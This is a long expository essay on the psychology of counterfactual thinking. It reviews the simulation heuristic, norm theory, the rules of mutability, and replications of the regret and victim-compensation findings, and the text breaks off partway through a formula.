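# The Psychology of Minimal Changes: How People Decide What Could Easily Have Happened

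## The simulation heuristic and the preference for removing surprises

Counterfactual thinking is imagining how past events could have gone differently. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo in 1914, the First World War would not have broken out that summer. The changed condition (the archduke survives) is the antecedent, and the supposed result (no war that summer) is the consequent. People make such claims when they look for causes, assign blame or regret a decision. Historians also make them, often without noticing, because calling the assassination a cause of the war implies that the war would have been less likely without it.

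Many changes to the past would have prevented a war, most of them absurd, so scholars who use counterfactuals need some way to choose among them. Many follow the minimal-rewrite rule, which favors counterfactuals that change as little of the actual past as possible. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, finds the idea in the work of the sociologist Max Weber and credits the name to Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin. As in a controlled experiment, changing only one thing ensures that any difference in the result has one source. Al Gore would have entered the White House in 2001 if a few ballots in Florida had been different. Making the Soviet Union a democracy by 1945 would mean changing decades of Russian history, and nobody could then tell which change had prevented the Cold War.

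To apply the rule, we have to assume that some possible pasts are closer to the actual one than others. People assume the same when they talk about near misses and close calls. But there is no agreed way to measure this closeness. A change might count as small because it alters only a few things slightly, because it was likely to happen, or because it comes easily to mind. Levy recommends "small and easily imaginable changes", as though smallness and ease went together. As a corollary, he adds that a rewrite is better the more likely its antecedent was beforehand, and the less likely the actual event was. Whether these measures agree is partly a psychological question, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to study around 1980.

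### How the heuristic works

Kahneman and Tversky had already described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. But many questions concern events for which nobody has examples to recall. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed that people answer these questions by constructing a mental model of the situation and running it.

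The person first sets the starting conditions, either keeping them realistic or changing one of them ("suppose her child had not been ill"), and then runs the model. The person may leave the outcome open, as when wondering how two friends will get on at their first meeting, or may choose an outcome and look for a path to it. The person then judges how prone the real situation was to produce an outcome by how easily the model seemed to reach it.

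People can use the same procedure to test whether event A caused event B, by imagining the situation without A and judging whether B would still happen. Kahneman and Tversky's example is the remark that a couple would have quarrelled even if she had not mentioned his mother.

They compare mental simulation to Monte Carlo methods, in which a statistician runs a model many times with random inputs and counts how often each result appears. The comparison is helpful, but a person imagining outcomes gets a feeling of how easily each one comes to mind, not a count. That feeling is a good substitute for the count only to the extent that what makes an outcome easy to imagine also makes it likely.

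It is also unclear how much to change at the first step. Someone asked what would follow if civil war broke out in Saudi Arabia could make only the changes that consistency requires, leaving the country as it is except for the war. Or they could also add whatever a civil war would make probable, revising the model until the war is as unsurprising as possible, perhaps by supposing a divided army or a disputed succession, before running it forward. The forecasts could differ a good deal, since the course of the war would depend on whether the army was loyal or divided. Kahneman and Tversky raise the question of which approach to take and leave it open. The minimal-rewrite rule favours the first approach, though Levy concedes that changing a single factor is an ideal historians can only approximate, because social conditions depend on one another.

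### Two missed flights

The best-known demonstration concerns two travellers, Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who share a limousine to the airport for different flights scheduled to leave at the same time. Traffic holds them up, and they arrive thirty minutes after the scheduled departure time. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, while Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When Kahneman and Tversky asked students who would be more upset, 96% chose Mr Tees.

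Both men have missed their planes, and both had expected to, so disappointed expectations cannot explain the difference. Kahneman and Tversky explain it by how much easier it is for Mr Tees to imagine arriving five minutes earlier than for Mr Crane to imagine saving thirty. Since Mr Crane could presumably imagine even a unicorn, they reasoned that something must constrain this kind of fantasy, and they wanted to find out what.

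Respondents judged how other people would feel, so the 96% is evidence of a shared expectation but little direct evidence of how travellers feel. The result also doesn't show whether the ease or the size of the change matters, because five minutes is both easier to make up than thirty and a shorter time. Separating the two requires a case in which the easier change is not also the smaller one.

### The death of Mr Jones

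In Kahneman and Tversky's accident study, students read about Mr Jones, a 47-year-old banking executive driving home from work. A traffic light turns amber as he reaches a major intersection. He could easily go through, but he brakes hard, which his family recognises as something he often does. When the light changes, he starts to cross, and a truck driven by a teenage boy on drugs hits his car at top speed and kills him.

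The story came in two versions. In the route version, Mr Jones leaves the office at his regular time but takes the shore road, because the day is exceptionally clear and he wants to enjoy the view. In the time version, he takes his regular route but leaves early to do some chores for his wife. The route version also mentions that he sometimes left early, and the time version that he sometimes drove along the shore. The students then completed the sentence "If only..." as the family and friends might have. Psychologists call this undoing, which means imagining a change to past events that would have prevented the outcome.

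| What the first answer changed | Route version (unusual route) | Time version (unusual departure) |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 33 (51%) | 8 (13%) |
| Time of departure | 2 (3%) | 16 (26%) |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 (22%) | 19 (31%) |
| The boy's presence | 13 (20%) | 18 (29%) |
| Something else | 3 (5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Total | 65 | 62 |

(The text of the 1981 report puts the groups at 62 and 61, which does not fit its own table. The percentages here use the column totals, and they agree with the proportions that Frank, Koppen and colleagues, in *Predicting Without Modeling*, give for the version published in 1982.)

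Of the 59 answers that changed the route or the time, 49 (83%) restored the normal one. Although both versions involve the same two roads, half the readers moved Mr Jones to his regular road when he had taken the shore road, and only about one in eight moved him to the shore road when he had taken his regular one.

More strikingly, none of the students mentioned that Mr Jones would have driven through the intersection safely if he had reached it two or three seconds earlier.

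The results fit the theory less well than summaries of the study suggest. In the time version, the unusual departure was only the third most common change, after the amber light and the boy. The changes to the amber light are also hard for the theory to explain. Mr Jones usually braked, so the 33 readers who had him drive on replaced a usual action with an unusual one. Kahneman and Tversky do not discuss this. Perhaps the remark that he "could easily have gone through" led readers to make this change.

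The story also has a confound, because it gives reasons for Mr Jones's unusual actions (the view, the chores) but not for his usual ones, which need none. Trabasso and Bartolone, two researchers on story comprehension, pointed this out in 2003 and tested the story again with and without the reasons. Their readers ranked four "if only" sentences by how likely each was to be on the family's mind, with 1 as the most likely. Frank and colleagues report that the unusual route had an average rank of 1.59 with its reason and 2.04 without, while the unusual departure time had 1.88 and 2.61. Random ranking would give an average of 2.5, so the early departure did no better than chance when it was unexplained. Some of the readers' apparent preference for restoring what was normal was therefore a tendency to change whatever the story had dwelt on. Ball (2004), in *An Investigation of Biased Depictions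 of Normality in Counterfactual Scenario Studies*, similarly concluded that in stories about victims, how a story conveys that something is normal can matter more than whether it is.

### Downhill, uphill and horizontal

Kahneman and Tversky sort the changes people make to a story into three kinds. A downhill change removes something surprising or makes the story more coherent in some other way. An uphill change adds something unlikely. A horizontal change swaps one arbitrary value for another that is equally likely, such as arriving at 5:42 and ten seconds instead of 5:42 and thirteen. In their results, downhill changes were the most common, uphill changes were relatively rare, and horizontal changes did not occur.

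The terms "downhill" and "uphill" come from cross-country skiing. Exceptional events are peaks and normal ones are valleys, and a short run down from A to B may be a long climb from B to A. Physical distance is the same in both directions, but Kahneman and Tversky propose that an exception is psychologically closer to the norm it violates than the norm is to the exception. Kahneman later developed norm theory with Dale Miller to explain what makes a feature easy to alter.

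The asymmetry makes some sense, because Mr Jones took his regular road on most days. A past in which he takes it was therefore more probable beforehand than one in which he tries the shore, and Levy's corollary about probability would also favour it. If people always undid events by imagining the most likely alternative, the ease of imagining an alternative would be a fair guide to whether it could easily have happened.

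But they also ignore horizontal changes, so the change that comes to mind most easily is not always the one closest to what happened. The least probable condition of the accident was that two vehicles reached the same spot within a second or so of each other. A tiny shift in timing would have prevented this, and many such shifts were about as likely as what happened, such as a slower lift at the office or a longer wait at an earlier light. Nearly all the ways Mr Jones could easily have lived are of this sort. The change that readers preferred was thus neither the physically smallest nor the removal of the least probable condition. "If only he had gone home the usual way" is probably true, but it is useless as advice about driving, because the story gives no reason to think the shore road more dangerous than the regular one.

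Historians who follow the minimal-rewrite rule sometimes choose the kind of change that the students passed over. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) thinks it better to remove Ronald Reagan from the end of the Cold War by moving John Hinckley's bullet a few millimetres closer to a vital organ than by devising an elaborate defeat in the 1980 election. Moving the bullet is a small physical change, like the three seconds in Mr Jones's case. Lebow wants a mechanism as well as a small change, so he objects to the old speculation about an uglier Cleopatra because nothing in the circumstances would have made her nose different.

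The students may have left out the three seconds because of what they were asked. They had to say what a grieving family would say, and a family looks for something definite to focus on. If they had been asked how close Mr Jones came to surviving, some of them might have mentioned the timing. Kahneman and Tversky describe the results as evidence of shared norms about which fantasies are appropriate, which is a more modest claim than one about everything people can imagine.

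### The focus rule

Only about a quarter of the readers removed the boy, although most people would call his driving the cause of the accident. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that so few did because the story had directed attention to Mr Jones. They call this the focus rule, meaning that people tend to alter a story by changing some property of the person or thing they are mainly concerned with.

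To test it, they wrote a new ending in which the boy is named Tom Searler. His father has just found him at home on drugs, as often happened. They quarrel, and Tom grabs the keys from the living-room table and drives off. Some students completed "If only..." on behalf of Tom's relatives and others on behalf of Mr Jones's. Of those who answered for Tom's family, 68% removed him from the scene, most often by changing what happened with the keys. Of those who answered for Mr Jones's family, 28% mentioned Tom.

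Attention may not be the whole explanation, since Tom's family could have hidden the keys and Mr Jones's could not. Either way, both groups had read the same account, so the accident was equally close to not happening in both cases, but the alternative that came to mind depended on which family they were considering.

### Why plans look safer than they are

People simulate the future as well as the past, and Kahneman and Tversky expected the preference for downhill steps to cause serious errors in forecasts. They had no data on this and offered their predictions as hypotheses.

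In their view, a convincing scenario leads from the present to the target outcome through a series of intermediate events, none of them very surprising. Based on informal observation, they thought that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its least plausible step than on the number of steps. They predicted that people would overestimate the likelihood of outcomes that arrive through dramatic turning points and underestimate the likelihood of those that build up slowly. They also expected people to favour an event with one plausible story over an event that could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely.

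A plan is a chain of plausible steps, and its failure is an event that can come about in many unlikely ways. Take a project of twenty independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success. The chance that all of them succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A project with twenty steps, each 95% likely to go as planned, will probably fail, even though it is sensible to expect each step to succeed. A ten-step version would succeed about 60% of the time. A planner who judges a project by its least likely step would see no difference between the two, because that step is equally likely to succeed in both. These odds hold only if the steps are independent. If all twenty go well or badly together because the same competent manager runs them, the chance of success could be much higher, up to 95% in the extreme case.

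The probability of an alternative history is also the product of the probabilities of all its steps, each given those before it. Lebow illustrates this with the suggestion that if Mozart had lived longer, a new musical style would have led to a weaker romanticism and a milder nationalism, preventing both world wars and the Holocaust. Each step may sound possible, but a long chain of them can make the outcome improbable even when the initial change is tiny.

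### Does ease do the work?

The studies of Mr Jones and the two travellers showed which alternatives people choose. Kahneman and Tversky inferred that these alternatives were easier to imagine, but did not measure how easily people imagined them. Later researchers have tried to measure this.

Woltin and Epstude (2023), in *Should I Have Been More Careful or Less Careless?*, relied on the fact that the same change can often be described in two ways. In their first experiment, 118 people read about a woman who fails to get a job and wrote down what she should have done more of, or less of, for things to turn out better. On a five-point scale, they rated the "more" thoughts as having greater impact (4.03 against 3.25), a measure that combined plausibility, persuasiveness and the likelihood of changing behaviour. They did not rate them as significantly easier to produce. In the second experiment,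 290 people wrote about bad experiences of their own and did find the "more" thoughts easier to produce.

The third experiment is the most informative. Half of the 210 participants read that the woman got the job, and had to imagine how she might have lost it. These participants found "less" thoughts easier (3.99 against 3.31) and more plausible (4.00 against 3.52) than "more" thoughts. This reversal rules out a simple liking for the word "more" as the explanation. In a fourth experiment, participants could use either form, and they mostly wrote "more" when they imagined better outcomes and "less" when they imagined worse ones.

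Ease and plausibility moved together, as the simulation heuristic predicts, but this does not show that one produced the other. Woltin and Epstude measured ease with a single question, asked after people had written their thoughts, and they call the evidence that ease explains the result far from conclusive. People may simply expect good results to come from doing more and bad results from doing less, which could raise both ratings. Since participants wrote their own thoughts, those in the "less" group may also have proposed different and weaker changes.

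Woltin and Epstude review earlier work that gives mixed evidence on whether counterfactuals are easier to imagine when they are closer to reality. Matthew Stanley and colleagues found in 2017 that people judge a counterfactual easier to imagine and more plausible when the world in which it holds seems more similar to the actual one. But in 2013 Felipe De Brigard, Karl Szpunar and colleagues found that when people imagined the same counterfactuals repeatedly, the alternatives became easier to imagine but seemed less plausible.

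## Norm theory: what makes a feature of the past easy to change

The simulation heuristic depends on how easily people can imagine a change, but Kahneman and Tversky had only a rough account of what makes a change easy to imagine. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) tried to give a fuller one. They proposed that people judge how normal an event is by comparing it with alternatives that come to mind after it has happened. These alternatives include any expectations people had beforehand, but often they had none.

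Suppose a diner winces after tasting the soup, and then a second guest stifles a cry over soup from the same tureen. Someone watching from the next table is not surprised, even if they did not predict the cry, because hearing it brings the first guest's wince back to mind. At other times people compare an event with an alternative they construct rather than one they remember. For example, if Marty is fond of his aunt and shows his emotions readily, a friend may be surprised that he does not cry at her funeral, even if he rarely cries and no one else there is crying.

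### Normality is not probability

In Kahneman and Miller's model, a probe (an event, or the name of a category such as "dog") activates a set of remembered or constructed alternatives, some more strongly than others. Each alternative has values on several attributes, as a dog has a size and a degree of friendliness. Adding up the activation behind each value gives that value's availability. The normality of a value is its availability divided by the highest availability of any value of the same attribute:

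normality of x = availability of x ÷ highest availability.

The most available value therefore always has a normality of 1.

In an invented example, a woman has an accident on her way home. It brings to mind her usual main road, with an availability of 8, and a country lane, with an availability of 2. Later, a new bridge gives her a third route, also with an availability of 8.

| Route | Availability | Normality | Share of total, two routes | Share of total, three routes |
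|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Country lane | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| New bridge | 8 | 1 | – | 0.44 |

Like probabilities, the shares must add up to one, so adding the bridge reduces the shares of the main road and the lane. Their normality scores stay the same because normality has no fixed total. Ten mutually exclusive alternatives to an event cannot all be probable, but they could all have a normality close to 1. Someone who thinks of many ways a disaster might have been avoided can feel that every one of them came close to happening.

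Even the shares would match real probabilities only if experiences came to mind in proportion to how often they occurred. Kahneman and Miller cite evidence that recent and distinctive experiences count for more, so one memorable drive down the lane could outweigh a dozen dull ones.

Normality also does not follow a basic law of probability. Hearing that the favourite lost the first set of a tennis match may be more surprising than hearing that the favourite lost the first set and won the match. The second outcome is less probable, but listeners compare it with other combinations of first set and final result, and it does not stand out among them.

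An event can seem abnormal even though it mostly calls up things that resemble it. Kahneman and Miller argue that this is because the alternatives need to share only some features of the event, which they call immutable, and can vary in the rest. They illustrate this with a result from the psychologist Paul Slovic. One group rated the attractiveness of a 7/36 chance to win $9 at 9.4 out of 20 on average. Another group rated the same bet with an added 29/36 chance of losing five cents at 14.4, even though the added loss makes the bet worse. Kahneman and Miller suggest that people treat the possibility of a loss as an immutable feature of the second bet, so they compare it only with other bets that carry a risk, most of which are less generous. Another possible explanation is that the five cents just made $9 look large.

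### The rules of mutability

Mutability is how readily people alter a feature when they imagine alternatives to an event. Kahneman and Miller propose that a possibility seems close if changing a few mutable features is enough to reach it, and they suggest several rules for what makes a feature mutable.

**Exceptions are more mutable than routines.** The evidence is the story of Mr Jones's accident, which has the weaknesses already described. This rule is the most consistent with probability.

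**People imagine improvements more readily than deteriorations.** In unpublished research from 1985, Daniel Read taught people a simple card game, showed them two players' hands and asked them to reverse the result by changing one card, either weakening the winning hand or strengthening the losing one. Strong hands are rarer than weak ones, so the rule about exceptions suggests that people would weaken the winner, but a significant majority strengthened the loser.

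The two rules conflict in this case, and people followed the one that favors the less probable change. Turning a weak hand into a strong one replaces something common with something rare, which is an uphill change in the terms of the simulation heuristic. Kahneman and Miller report the result openly, but they give no way to predict which rule people will follow.

**Effects are more mutable than causes.** Kahneman and Miller gave people a list of ten weightlifters, with each man's body weight and best lift. Both numbers rose steadily until the tenth man, who was either 3 kg heavier than the ninth and lifted 30 kg more, or 30 kg heavier and lifted only 3 kg more. Most people found this entry surprising and changed one number to make it fit. Of those, 86% changed the lift rather than the body weight.

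Kahneman and Miller's suggestion that people alter unreliable information to fit reliable information could also explain the result, since a best lift is a less reliable measure of a man's strength than the scales are of his weight. In later experiments on stories, people changed the cause instead. *Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016), a review of the field, gives the example of a library that closes early because it is short of staff, so that a student cannot work there. People imagine that there had been no shortage. But when the first event is a reason and the second an action, as when Paul goes to a party because he wants to see old friends, they change the action. The weightlifting and story results may differ because the tasks did. The weightlifting readers were correcting a number that looked wrong, whereas the readers of stories were trying to prevent a bad outcome, and an effect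 is hard to remove while its cause is still in place.

People change features of the focal person more readily than features of the background. When Read asked people to complete "A would have won if..." about a card game, most changed A's cards, although changing B's would have worked equally well. In another of his tests, Helen pulls out to overtake a truck and finds a car coming straight at her, but there is no collision. When asked how the accident was avoided, most people described something Helen did, even though they knew nothing about what the other driver could have done. These results extend the focus rule from the accident study to cases where nobody is grieving or looking for someone to blame.

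**Later items are more mutable than earlier ones.** When asked to quickly change one letter of the pair XF, most people change the F. A later experiment by Miller and Saku Gunasegaram applied the idea to chance events. In the version Byrne gives, Alicia and Laura each toss a coin and will win $1,000 apiece if the coins match. Alicia tosses heads, then Laura tosses tails. People expect Laura to feel more guilt and get more of the blame. A student replication, *The temporality-effect in counterfactual thinking* (2023), reproduced all the results of two earlier studies of this effect, including the finding that people consider the second event easier to change.

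The coin toss is the clearest case of two changes that are equally close to what happened but not equally mutable. The tosses differ only in their order. Changing either coin would have won the money, both changes are equally small, and each had a probability of one half.

### Why oxygen does not cause fires

Kahneman and Miller also used norms to explain which of an event's many conditions people call its cause. Someone who asks why John was angry implies that it would have been normal for him not to be. The person wants to know what explains the difference between what happened and a more normal alternative, so a good answer has to mention a condition that could easily have been otherwise. That condition cannot be a default value, Kahneman and Miller's term for a value that people take for granted when they think of such events.

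This is why it sounds odd to say that oxygen caused a fire, an example borrowed from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Without oxygen there would have been no fire, but oxygen is present in nearly every alternative that a fire brings to mind. The remark makes sense only where oxygen should have been absent, as in a sealed chamber that engineers filled with another gas.

A cause need not be rare, however. Kahneman and Miller note that people "explain" odd driving by saying that the driver is elderly or a woman, though neither is unusual. They think this happens because people imagine a middle-aged man as the default driver. This default reflects a stereotype more than the actual mix of drivers.

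Hart and Honoré's other example concerns a man with a stomach ulcer who eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer, but they need not disagree about anything. The wife remembers many days when her husband had the ulcer and felt well, so she wants to know why today is different. The doctor compares him with other patients and wants to know why he gets indigestion when they do not.

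An experiment by Miller supports this reading. When asked why they had gone into nursing, student nurses more often mentioned the merits of the profession, while graduate nurses more often mentioned their own qualities. The difference disappeared when the question stated the comparison, either with other professions or with friends who had chosen differently. The two groups had apparently been answering different questions. Two historians arguing about the cause of a war could be doing the same, if one is asking why it began that summer and the other why it began in Europe.

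The feature people most readily change in imagination is not the same as the one they call the cause. In a version of the Jones story that Byrne describes, people name the drunk driver as the cause of the accident, but their "if only" thoughts are about Mr Jones's route. Being easy to imagine otherwise may be necessary for something to be seen as a cause, but it is not enough.

Whether the more unusual factor is the better one to cite depends on how the factors combine to produce the outcome. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models a speaker who tries to help a listener learn how to bring an outcome about. The speaker should cite the rarer of two factors if the outcome needs both, and the more common one if either is enough. *Plural Causes* summarises other recent theories, in which people imagine many possible situations, mostly normal ones, and judge how consistently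 the outcome depends on each factor across them. In these theories, people's judgments depend both on what is normal and on how the factors combine.

### Measuring mutability

Calling a feature mutable explains nothing if the only evidence is that people changed it. Kahneman and Miller's remedy is to vary one thing that should make an alternative more available, hold everything else constant, and see whether judgements change as predicted. This can test one rule at a time. But they don't assign weights to the rules, so one of the rules would have fitted whichever hand people had changed in the card game. Most "if only" thoughts involve constructing alternatives that never happened, and Kahneman and Miller concede that they understand this process far less well than how people retrieve alternatives from memory.

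The structure of the story provides one independent measure. Trabasso and Bartolone mapped the causal links between the clauses of the Jones story, and Frank and colleagues used that map to calculate how closely each event was tied to the rest of the text. This measure accounted for 81% of the variation in how often the original students had changed each event, which is a strong result given that it makes no use of what was normal for Mr Jones. But the result rests on only eight percentages, and Trabasso and Bartolone drew the map after the students' answers had been published.

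A second approach infers mutability from judgements about causes. In a 2024 study by Thanawala and Erb, Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, Brad switches on a scanner that would stop it, and Clara unplugs the scanner, so the package gets through. Participants judged how far Anna and Clara had caused this, with the three actions in different orders. Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, fitted a model to the answers. It assumes that people imagine many versions of the episode, and that in each version an action either stays as it was, with probability s, or is drawn afresh according to how normal it is:

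chance of value x = s × (1 if x actually happened, otherwise 0) + (1 − s) × normal probability of x.

A low s means high mutability. The model did not require s to fall with time, but the best estimates were 0.92 for the first action, 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third. People apparently held the first action nearly fixed and reimagined the third most of the time.

The model's predictions correlated with average judgements at 0.88. A rival model, in which people prefer to call recent events causes and don't imagine any alternatives, reached 0.81. On a measure that penalises complexity, the difference between the two models was about one and a half times its standard error, which is suggestive but not decisive. All the data also come from one story about a parcel.

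### What people can control

Kahneman and Miller's list omits the controllability effect, which later became one of the best-known tendencies. Byrne describes a story in which Steven gets home too late to save his dying wife after being delayed by a traffic jam and a stop for a beer. People more often imagine him skipping the beer than avoiding the jam, regardless of which delay was less likely.

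A choice can count as controllable even when the person making it has no way of knowing which option is better. *Imaginative Thought* describes a task in which a friend can win chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head in thirty seconds. She picks one of two sealed envelopes and gets a hard problem, such as 67 × 83, instead of an easy one, such as 7 × 3. People tend to say "if only she had chosen the other envelope", and seldom mention the time limit or the lack of pen and paper.

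The effect may apply more to readers of stories than to people looking back on their own lives. Across eight studies, Girotto (2007), in *Post-decisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers*, found that readers undid a character's choice to tackle a problem, while people who had themselves made the same choice and failed altered features of the problem. *Do episodic counterfactual thoughts focus on personally controllable action?* offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. People focus more on their own part in situations they started, and the difference lies mainly in whether they change something about themselves or about others, not in how controllable it was.

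The tendency to imagine changing what one could control may also develop late. Jones, Gautam and Redshaw (2025), in *The Role of Controllability and Foreseeability in Children's Counterfactual Emotions*, tested 336 children aged four to nine. After a bad result, the younger children were sadder about the parts they could not have controlled or foreseen. Children were eight or nine before many of them felt sadder about the parts they could have. The study measured sadness, not which changes the children imagined, but it gives little support to the idea that children focus on control from the start when they imagine alternatives.

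### Sampling what is likely and good

*How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019), a review of work across the cognitive sciences, replaces the list of rules with two general factors. It concludes that the possible actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. This would explain the preference for routine (routines are likely) and the card game (a better hand is desirable). It also reverses Kahneman and Tversky's simulation heuristic, in which an alternative seems plausible because it was easy to imagine. On the newer account, people think of an alternative early because they already consider it plausible.

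*Memory Modeling of Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Aka and colleagues, 2024) tested several influences at once. In the first experiment, participants rated how much they would like to eat each of 188 fruits and vegetables and how likely they were to do so. A week later, they named the last one they had eaten and listed ten others they could have eaten instead. Because the ratings came first, the alternatives people listed could not have influenced those ratings, which avoids the circularity problem in norm theory.

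Liking, likelihood and similarity to the food actually eaten were each associated, on their own, with the foods people listed. Liking and likelihood were hard to separate because their correlation was 0.96. Wang and colleagues then estimated the influence of each factor with the others held constant. For the items after the first, how often the food's name appears in ordinary English had the largest weight, at 0.92 on a common scale. The weights were 0.72 for likelihood, 0.42 for liking and 0.06 for similarity, which was not clearly different from zero.

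In norm theory, an event brings to mind alternatives that resemble it. The weak effect of similarity is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because the instructions had already restricted everyone to fruit and vegetables, so all the alternatives shared what Kahneman and Miller would probably call the immutable feature. The effect of word frequency matters more for judging what was possible. An alternative may come to mind partly because its name is common, which has no bearing on whether it nearly happened.

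*Plausibility in episodic counterfactual thinking does not depend on the difficulty* (Morales-Torres, Miceli and De Brigard, 2026) compares sampling with ease most directly. In the first experiment, with 91 people, plausibility was related to both difficulty and vividness but did not depend solely on either. In the other experiments, the first alternatives people imagined to events in their own lives were the most plausible and vivid, with no matching change in difficulty.

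An earlier conference paper from the same group, *Plausibility sampling rather than difficulty influences sequential selection of episodic counterfactual thoughts*, describes two such experiments. Participants recalled an event and imagined four alternatives to it, one after another, rating each on five-point scales. In the second experiment, which had 332 participants, plausibility ratings fell by 0.38 points between the first alternative and the fourth, and vividness ratings fell by 0.26. Difficulty ratings rose by 0.13, which was not statistically significant.

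These results suggest that ease does not fully explain plausibility, though difficulty did rise slightly in both experiments, as the older theory would predict. "Plausible" here means that the participants themselves thought the alternative likely. If people first think of alternatives they consider likely, those alternatives will be a good guide to what could have happened only when people's judgments of likelihood are accurate.

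The plausibility of a counterfactual also depends on how likely its outcome would be if its antecedent were true. Byrne reports an experiment by John Petrocelli and colleagues in which Sam picks door 3 on a game show, but the prize question is behind door 2. Sam had either wavered between the two doors or always favoured door 3, and he knew either a lot or nothing about the question's topic. People held Sam most responsible for losing when he had nearly chosen door 2 and would probably have answered correctly. They can evidently consider both probabilities when a story states them, but how easily they imagine Sam choosing door 2 reflects only how likely he was to choose it.

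Probability and value don't explain every preference either. They don't distinguish Laura's coin from Alicia's, so Quillien and colleagues need a separate parameter for the order of events. The few seconds that would have saved Mr Jones were also both likely and valuable, but no student mentioned them. Perhaps such alternatives have the same disadvantage as the rarer vegetables, since reaching a junction three seconds sooner lacks the familiarity and ready name of "his usual route".

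## Regret, compensation and blame: how well the effects hold up

Norm theory predicts that people have stronger emotional reactions to an event when its causes were abnormal, a hypothesis Kahneman and Miller call emotional amplification. An abnormal cause makes it easy to think of a normal alternative, and a misfortune hurts more when people can easily imagine having escaped it. The two travellers who missed their flights were an early example, and Kahneman and Miller describe several more.

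In one scenario, Mr Adams has an accident while driving home by his regular route, and Mr White has a similar one on a route he takes only when he wants a change of scenery. Of 92 people, 82% expected Mr White to be more upset. People expect more regret after a bad outcome if it followed unusual behaviour, which later researchers call the exceptionality effect.

In another story, one driver almost never picks up hitchhikers and another often does. Each gives a ride to a man who robs him. Of 138 people, 88% expected more regret from the driver who had broken his habit, but 77% thought that others would criticise the one who often picked up hitchhikers more. Regret therefore can't simply be a matter of blaming yourself as others would. Expecting more regret from the first driver has some basis in probability, because on most days he would have driven past. But the second driver had taken the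 same risk many times, so he has more reason to change his ways.

The action effect is the tendency to expect more regret over something done than over something left undone. In one story, Mr Paul owns shares in company A, considers switching to company B and decides against it. Mr George switches from B to A. Each then learns that he would have been $1,200 better off with B, and 92% of 138 people expected Mr George to feel more regret. Kahneman and Miller's explanation is that people find it easier to imagine not doing what they did than doing what they didn't do. Probability is less help in explaining this result, because the story gives little reason to think that Mr George came closer to ending up with B than Mr Paul, who had considered switching to it.

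### Compensation for victims

In 1986, Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland tested whether abnormality also affects sympathy for victims. They told participants that their answers would show compensation boards how the public views different kinds of victim. In one study, a man is severely injured during a robbery at a store. Some participants read that this was the store he used most often, and others that it was a different one, for example because his regular store was closed for renovations. Kahneman and Miller report that participants recommended over $100,000 more in compensation when the man was not in his regular store.

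Participants rated the chance of being shot as very low in both stores, with no detectable difference, so the extra money did not reflect a belief that the shooting was less likely in one of them. Kahneman and Miller think people took the robbery and its location for granted, and then found it more normal for a man to be shot where he usually shops.

In a second study, a man survives a plane crash in a remote area and dies of exposure while walking to safety. Participants recommended more compensation for his family if he died within a quarter of a mile of safety than if he died 75 miles away. As with the missed flights, the change that is easier to imagine is also physically smaller, but the family's loss is the same in both versions.

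### The replications

Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated the hitchhiker, route and robbery studies. They preregistered their work, publicly recording their plans before collecting data, and recruited 342 Americans online for each of two experiments. The first experiment used all three stories and the second used only the robbery.

The robbery results below are given as d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary from person to person.

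| Story and judgement | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker: more regret for the driver who broke his habit | 88% | 92% |
| Hitchhiker: more criticism for the habitual driver | 77% | 91% |
| Route: the driver on the unusual route more upset | 82% | 81% |
| Robbery: more compensation in the unusual store | d = 0.36 | d = 0.09 and 0.05 |
| Robbery: more regret in the unusual store | not measured | d = 0.50 and 0.56 |

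The regret stories gave nearly the same results after thirty years, but the compensation effect almost vanished. In the first experiment, Kutscher and Feldman told participants that a typical award was $500,000, and the answers clustered around that figure. When they removed it from the second experiment, the answers spread out, but the difference between the stores stayed negligible.

The replications are fairly strong, though not conclusive, evidence against the original result. Miller and McFarland had not published the full text of their story, so Kutscher and Feldman had to reconstruct it. The 95% confidence interval for the original effect ran from 0.03 to 0.68, so the evidence for any effect was weak to begin with. The intervals in the replications reached about 0.3, so a small effect remains possible.

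Kutscher and Feldman suggest that people deciding compensation try to assess the harm objectively, as a juror would, whereas people asked about regret imagine the victim's feelings. Participants also expected more regret when the man had gone to the other store for a change of pace than when his usual store was closed, but this difference was statistically clear only in the second experiment.

In the route story, participants also rated how far each accident was "just a random coincidence", and the averages were almost identical (5.74 and 5.67 out of 7). Yet two thirds said the driver on the unusual route was the less lucky of the two. They had to choose one, so a slight leaning would have been enough to decide their answer. Still, many people evidently felt that one man had worse luck while seeing both accidents as equally random.

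### How large is the effect?

*Impact of past behavior normality* (Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 48 samples. In 35 of them, participants judged one version of a story at a time, usually with separate groups for the routine and the unusual version. The average effect in these samples was g = 0.60 (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.79), where g is d corrected for small samples. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the unusual version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the routine version about two times in three.

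In the other 13 samples, people compared two characters side by side, as in the hitchhiker story, and the average effect was g = 1.98. Fillon and colleagues think this design exaggerates the effect by creating an artificial contrast. When two drivers differ only in their habits, readers can easily guess that the habits are supposed to matter. In everyday life, people rarely have a matched pair to compare.

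The two designs also measure different things. A side-by-side question asks who would feel worse, not how much worse. If everyone thought Mr White would be very slightly more upset than Mr Adams, ratings would show a tiny difference, but 100% would choose Mr White. Kutscher and Feldman's conversions from percentages agree with the formula

d = (2p − 1) ÷ √(p(1 − p)),

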